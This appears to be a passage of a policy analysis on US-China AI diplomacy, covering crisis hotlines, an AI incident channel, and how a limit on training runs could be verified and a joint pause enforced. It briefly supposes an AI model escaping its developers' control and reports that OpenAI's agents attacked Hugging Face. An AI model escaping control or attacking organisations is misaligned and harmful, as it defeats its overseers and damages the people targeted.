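The two countries already have hotlines, and Beijing has sometimes left them unanswered. They agreed on a line between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese counterparts who did not take their calls. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing refused a call from the US defence secretary.

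Military hotlines between the two countries have usually failed for political reasons rather than technical ones. A Chinese officer who answers the phone may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has decided on its position. Beijing also refuses contact as a form of protest. In August 2022 it cancelled several military channels because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and it restored them only after Biden and Xi met in California.

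The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked better partly because operators at both ends sent test messages every hour. When war broke out in the Middle East in 1967, the leaders used a link they knew was working.

An AI channel might work better than the military channels. A model may escape without anyone intending it, so Beijing would have less reason to punish Washington by ignoring Washington's call. Civilian officials could answer it, and China would want to hear quickly about a dangerous American model. But these advantages would be smallest if an AI incident happened during a confrontation over Taiwan, when each side would be most likely to suspect an attack.

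In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The advice is sound, but Beijing cancelled these talks, among others, in 2022. Regular meetings give officials practice and familiar contacts, but they have not stopped Chinese leaders from breaking off contact in protest.

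At the September summit, the two governments also promised to repair communication between their armed forces, which would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Chinese statement gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The governments will have to coordinate the memorandum with the AI channel, because in the first hours of an incident nobody may know whether an AI system or a military unit caused it.

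### China's parallel organisation

In July 2026 China also launched an international body that does not include the United States, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It began with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) describes AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly poorer ones, which would make 29 with China. Beijing presents the organisation as a way to share AI more widely instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

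Its members care at least as much about access to the technology as about safety. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", an obvious reference to American chip controls.

The organisation cannot replace the bilateral talks, because the companies that build the most powerful models are mostly American and the US government is not a member. It does help Beijing politically. While Trump tells the UN that he rejects global rules, China can point to a group of countries that want some. Those countries may also become customers for Chinese models. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to place AI in a wider framework that included more countries. If Beijing refused to move forward with Washington without such a framework, it would slow the narrow technical work that an incident channel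 requires.

### How each position reads the record

Bessent's approach assumes that the United States can talk to China and put pressure on it at the same time. He Lifeng met Bessent twelve days after the American accusations about distillation, and Xi met Trump despite the November chip rule. These meetings show that pressure need not end the talks. But Beijing has so far promised almost nothing that would require it to give anything up, so there is little evidence of whether pressure can produce concessions.

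Pottinger and Gallagher dismissed the 2023 AI dialogue as a poor result for Biden's diplomacy, and they could reasonably say the same of most of what has followed. The second round promised in 2024 did not happen, and the officials who ran the first one left. Harding is less critical of Trump's diplomacy and expects future meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. But a commitment can be tested only if it is specific enough to break. The commitment to a November exchange came closest to being that specific, though the two texts differ on whether the exchange had to happen in November or by then.

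Supporters of managed coexistence see these agreements as a foundation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Xiao also wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition. The Lima statement, which came six months after the Geneva talks, is mild evidence that talks can lead to more definite agreements, although the leaders might have agreed on it without them.

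Critics are right that these agreements are not binding, but this matters less for the incident channel than for the rest. A government whose companies have lost control of a model will want the other side to know it was an accident, and it does not need a treaty to make it call. Restrictions on military AI, by contrast, require a government to give up something it may badly want during a war, when an unwritten understanding is very unlikely to hold.

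The two governments could also easily show that the channel works by each naming an office and exchanging a test message every week. Outsiders would then know that someone was answering, and a missed reply would reveal a problem long before an emergency.

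## What a binding AI agreement would require

The promises Washington and Beijing have made on AI so far require them to give up almost nothing. A stricter agreement would have to hold when one side could gain by breaking it, and making it a formal treaty would make that only somewhat more likely. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a US treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own, as Trump did in 2019 from the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. An agreement between rivals lasts mainly if each would notice the other cheating and could respond before the cheater benefited.

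### From shared tests to a joint slowdown

The agreements below run from the one that needs the least trust to the one that needs the most.

| Agreement | What a cheat would gain | How the other side might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and test methods | Very little, though a government could keep its best tests to itself | By running the agreed tests on the other country's public models |
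| Incident reports | It would avoid embarrassment and hide what its models can do | The victim traces the attack, or an employee talks |
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | A secret weapon that might also infect its own people | By testing models for dangerous biological skills, and through spies |
| Ban on AI control of nuclear launch | A faster or more certain response to an attack | Hardly at all, except through spies and defectors |
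| Limit on training runs | A stronger model than its rival may build | By counting chips, checking data centres and searching for hidden ones |
| Joint slowdown | A lead that grows while the other side waits | By all those means, plus checks on research itself |

This order reflects how much a country would lose if the other cheated. Ranking the agreements by how easily a country could hide its cheating would give a different order. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, but a program that can launch missiles could run on a few computers in a bunker. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for ordering nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter, and kept it secret until after the Cold War.

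Even a joint testing agreement would require more of American companies than of Chinese ones. Anyone can download China's open-weight models and test them without Beijing's permission, but Chinese testers cannot download the closed models of Anthropic or OpenAI.

A ban on AI-made biological weapons has a discouraging precedent. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing. An AI ban might do better because the US and Chinese governments also fear terrorists. In May 2026 Bessent said a US–China protocol was meant to ensure that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Each government could test its companies'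 models before release and block the dangerous ones. But users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a strict ban would restrict Chinese developers more than their American competitors, whose models are closed.

A joint slowdown needs the most trust partly because researchers can improve models by finding better methods in experiments too small for outsiders to notice. To check for such research, a government would have to know what individual scientists were working on.

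### Amodei's proposal to the Security Council

On September 23, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council to start with limited agreements on AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted governments to begin with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

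Starting with the ban makes political sense, since no government wants to defend using AI to make plagues. The reason for putting alerts last is less obvious. Warnings require less trust than inspections, and a day after Amodei spoke, the United States and China agreed to set up their own incident channel. But a global system is harder because many governments would have to believe a warning from any one of them, and verification would help with that.

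Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, disagreed and promised to put common safety standards at the centre of the G20's work when Britain leads it in 2027.

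Roytburg also points out that demanding rules on testing and verification would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet, including the one Amodei runs. At the same meeting, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, said his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards had blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Beijing could cite that case against any agreement that treated open models mainly as a danger.

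### Verifying a limit on training runs

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that published proposals would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. For comparison, Meta used roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of its Llama 3 model in 2024.

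To enforce any such limit, inspectors would have to track chips, check what known data centres do with them, and find undeclared data centres.

Each government would start by declaring its chips and where they are. Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. But they do not work out how each government would check the other's count. American inspectors would need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would want access to Nvidia's supply chain in return.

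Response times can also help to verify a chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which a trusted server sends the chip a request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply but could not make the chip seem closer than it is, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The method needs no new technology and reveals little except the chip's rough position, but it cannot locate a chip that a smuggler leaves disconnected.

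Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. In nuclear arms control, inspectors usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the 1987 missile treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two missiles looked the same from outside. They carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with radiation detectors. No instrument can yet measure whether a model is dangerous. A more realistic goal for inspectors is to establish how much computing a site did and whether the owner described it truthfully.

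To help inspectors verify compliance, a developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the work on computers that both countries trusted, and check whether they got the same result. They would also compare the total declared work with the site's electricity use. If a data centre ran at full power for 90 days but its declared work would have taken only 60, the owner would have to explain the other 30.

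| Method | State of development | What it could reveal to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Little that the rival cannot already see |
| Visits by inspectors | Familiar from arms control, but not set up for AI | Numbers and types of chips, site layout and security |
| Timing a chip's replies | Proposed, with existing technology | The chip's approximate location |
| Security features inside chips | Already in chips such as the H100, but not yet able to verify work in detail | Code or models, if the feature has a flaw |
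| Recording data traffic | Proposed | When and how heavily the site is used, and possibly the data itself |
| Measuring power and current | Under laboratory study | The timing and scale of training |
| Repeating samples of training | Proposed, and needs trusted computers | The model, code and data, if the trusted computers leak |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Whatever the staff know |

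*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale computing. Three use technical equipment: features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three gather information from people through whistleblowers, interviews and spies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but expected cheaters to get around the technical methods until engineers made much more progress.

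Existing chip features fall well short of what an agreement would need. Nvidia's H100 can run programs in a sealed area that even the chip's owner cannot see inside. In principle, a developer could use this to prove what a program did without revealing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an assessment that detailed checks are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", and warns that power and timing measurements can leak secrets from the sealed area.

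Monitoring equipment outside the chips may suit China better, because China would not have to trust American chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a group of computers and the outside world, as evidence for later checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current going into an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use of a finished model and work unrelated to AI. The recordings include training hidden inside declared use, which a cheater would probably try. An experiment on one instrumented chip does not show that the method would work in a building with 100,000 chips whose owner wants to deceive the inspectors.

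The need for secrecy would limit verification. An American company would not let Chinese inspectors near a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and China would be just as protective of its own models. A list of data centres would also give a rival a list of targets, a particular concern if both governments thought a rival might sabotage a bid for dominance. Gan's model of a joint pause includes only the financial cost of monitoring, but Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman arguing that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten security.

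### How large a hidden site would have to be

Inspectors cannot watch a data centre they do not know about. The size of the site a cheat would need follows from the limit:

**Chips = limit ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed × seconds)**

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of that, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 32,500 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts, including servers and networking. At that rate, a hidden site with 32,500 chips would need about 49 megawatts.

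| Limit, in operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | H100s needed for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.5 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 5 MW | 800 | 1.2 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 49 MW | 8,000 | 12 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 490 MW | 80,000 | 120 MW |

Satellites can usually find the larger AI data centres. One with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or big chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that size. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

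A limit of 10²⁷ operations is therefore fairly easy to police. To break it in a year, China would need a hidden site about as large as Huawei's Horinger campus. China could break a limit of 10²⁶ by running 8,000 chips for a year, a cluster just below the size that satellites find reliably. Under a limit of 10²⁵, inspectors would have to find one ordinary building among thousands. Stricter limits do more to prevent dangerous models but are harder to enforce.

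Using Chinese chips would make a training run harder to hide. Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 65,000 of them. If they were as energy-efficient as the chips at Horinger, the site would draw about 68 megawatts.

Better training methods would make a limit on computing harder to enforce. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take an eighth as many, and about 4,000 chips could train it in 90 days. To block that model, the governments would have to keep lowering the limit until they could no longer enforce it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists these advances among the core difficulties, along with methods for training one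 model across several distant sites.

Satellite monitoring also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide 10,000 chips, and perhaps 100,000 with difficulty. By their reading of Epoch AI's data, analysts can name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could probably trace many of the rest. That would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for 30 sites of the size needed for the 90-day run at 10²⁶.

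Teague and colleagues consider hidden data centres more likely to be underground or disguised as factories than underwater. They found that an underwater data centre could get enough power and cooling, but that its owner would struggle to repair it. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Engineers on land can replace a bad cable in minutes.

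Secret sites need people to build and run them, and those people may be the best source of information about them. An American engineer who revealed such a site might find a lawyer and a newspaper willing to help, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about one could go to prison for spying.

### How soon inspectors would have to catch a cheat

Discovering a violation is of little use to the other side if the cheat has already pulled ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a joint pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause takes 12 months to catch up, because its early progress comes mostly from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap narrows.

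However, chips keep getting better and more numerous during the pause. A follower that began to cheat after a year of compliance would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Gan also works out how likely detection has to be. In the paper's example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without getting caught is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1. If detection leads straight back to the race, a cheat can expect:

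**3.2 − 2.2 × (chance of getting caught in time)**

Cheating is no better than honesty once that chance reaches 32 percent. This threshold is encouragingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that worried about its rival miscalculating, or that didn't want to be overtaken, would demand a much higher chance.

As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster and cost more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs the two countries more than the pause is worth to them after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and a commitment by both sides to do the same safety research extends it to about 25. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause would never be worth starting. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause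 for five years from 2035.

The example uses invented values, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The model also gives reason to doubt the danger of cheating. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and passes the paused leader, the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced stage first. Cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, such as for launching a cyberattack.

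If the follower had as many chips as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chip controls that preserve the American advantage in computing power could therefore make a pause easier to enforce, which supporters of coexistence should take seriously. But the same advantage makes Beijing harder to persuade, because it would be agreeing to stop while it had fewer chips.

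### Whether strength or small agreements should come first

People who put deterrence first expect China to break an agreement or to drag out the talks while it catches up. Some add that American strength makes Beijing willing to talk. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China was interested in guardrails. Salib's threat of throttling also relies on pressure.

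Supporters of coexistence answer that a country has no reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind. They would start with modest deals that give officials practice in inspecting and reporting. The Fudan paper calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. By that test, each new American chip control makes the offer of cooperation less believable. But Beijing weakens this complaint by refusing to let in chips that Washington has licensed.

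The US–Soviet record gives some support to both. The 1972 arms agreements relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Regular inspections of missile sites began only with the 1987 treaty. A 1974 treaty to limit underground nuclear tests was not ratified until 1990, largely because Washington doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country went to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion together. The experiment helped settle the argument over measurement, which is good evidence that limited cooperation can build the means for a stronger agreement.

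But the 1987 treaty also followed a show of strength. When American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They came back in 1985, and two years later Moscow accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed in 1981, that both sides eliminate their missiles in that class. The deployment stopped the talks for more than a year before it contributed to a better result, and by then Gorbachev was in charge.

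The Soviet record on cheating is more consistent. The worst violation was of the Biological Weapons Convention, where nobody could check compliance. American satellites found the forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow eventually had to take it down. This suggests that the quality of inspection matters more than the rival's trustworthiness, and that a bare promise not to use AI for biological weapons would be a poor model for a larger agreement.

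Neither account fits China as well. For decades the United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal, but this did not bring Beijing into talks on limiting weapons. Friendlier relations did only a little better. In the 1990s China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the ban on nuclear tests, but it accepted no limit on its own arsenal.

Zhao attributes part of this to how each country judges aggression. Each government thinks it is only responding to the other. Chinese experts mostly judge a state by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war, so they see China's policy as defensive but not America's. American officials reply that they would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances, and that limiting the damage from an enemy attack is common sense. They also expect China to threaten nuclear escalation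 if it is losing a conventional war.

Zhao sees little prospect of arms control soon and wants both governments to examine how their own policies look from the other side. If he is right, neither more strength nor another round of talks will achieve much while the two governments interpret the same acts differently. The same could happen with AI if, for example, an American company called a powerful cyber model a defensive tool and Chinese officials saw it as preparation for an attack. Shared definitions could then be worth more than their place at the bottom of the ranking suggests.

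*Rethinking Strategic Stability with China* (Klingensmith, 2026) puts more weight on status. Klingensmith, who spent 20 years in nuclear work as a US military officer, argues that China resists arms control because it believes others deny it the rank it deserves. On this view, coercion has failed to produce stability, and recognition has not been tried. The theory would explain why Beijing insists on reciprocity in the AI talks and why it would reject any offer of permanent second place.

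A simpler explanation is that China fears exposure. A country with fewer missiles has more to lose by showing inspectors where they are, and a country with fewer chips may feel the same about its data centres. Trump gave China some recognition in May by endorsing Xi's description of the relationship, but four months later Zhao still expected no early agreement. Equal inspection rights and jointly designed equipment should help if the obstacle is status, but if China fears exposure, it will care more about methods that reveal very little.

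Time is a problem for both American camps. Washington and Moscow took 15 years to go from verifying arms agreements by satellite to allowing on-site inspections. There may be much less time for AI, whether the government spends it building up its strength or working through a series of small agreements.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Work on verification could start before either side has won that argument. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four ways joint safety research could go wrong. It might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

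| Area | Main risk in sharing it | How suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A partner could build in a hidden flaw that lets it cheat later | Better suited |
| Common procedures, such as what counts as an incident | A country could write the standards to favour its own companies | Better suited |
| Shared computers and software | The partner could use them to build stronger models | Harder |
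| Tests for dangerous abilities | They may reveal secrets about weapons or weak points in national networks | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues give an example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety methods can't be shared without also helping a rival build more capable AI. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it more useful as well as better behaved.

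By this ranking, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced in November may be one of the harder places to start. The two countries could share, with little risk, tests of whether a model obeys its instructions or hides mistakes. But sharing a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid would reveal a good deal about how power grids are vulnerable.

Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries might check AI commitments. They argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can cooperate.

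Export controls offer another chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests developing location checks and similar tools to catch smugglers now and verify AI agreements later. A supporter of deterrence-first could back that just to enforce the controls. But Beijing is unlikely to trust equipment that Washington designed to police it. Fudan scholars note that the American requirement to send H200s through the United States for testing has already increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Engineers from both countries would have to be able to take the devices apart, and preferably build them together.
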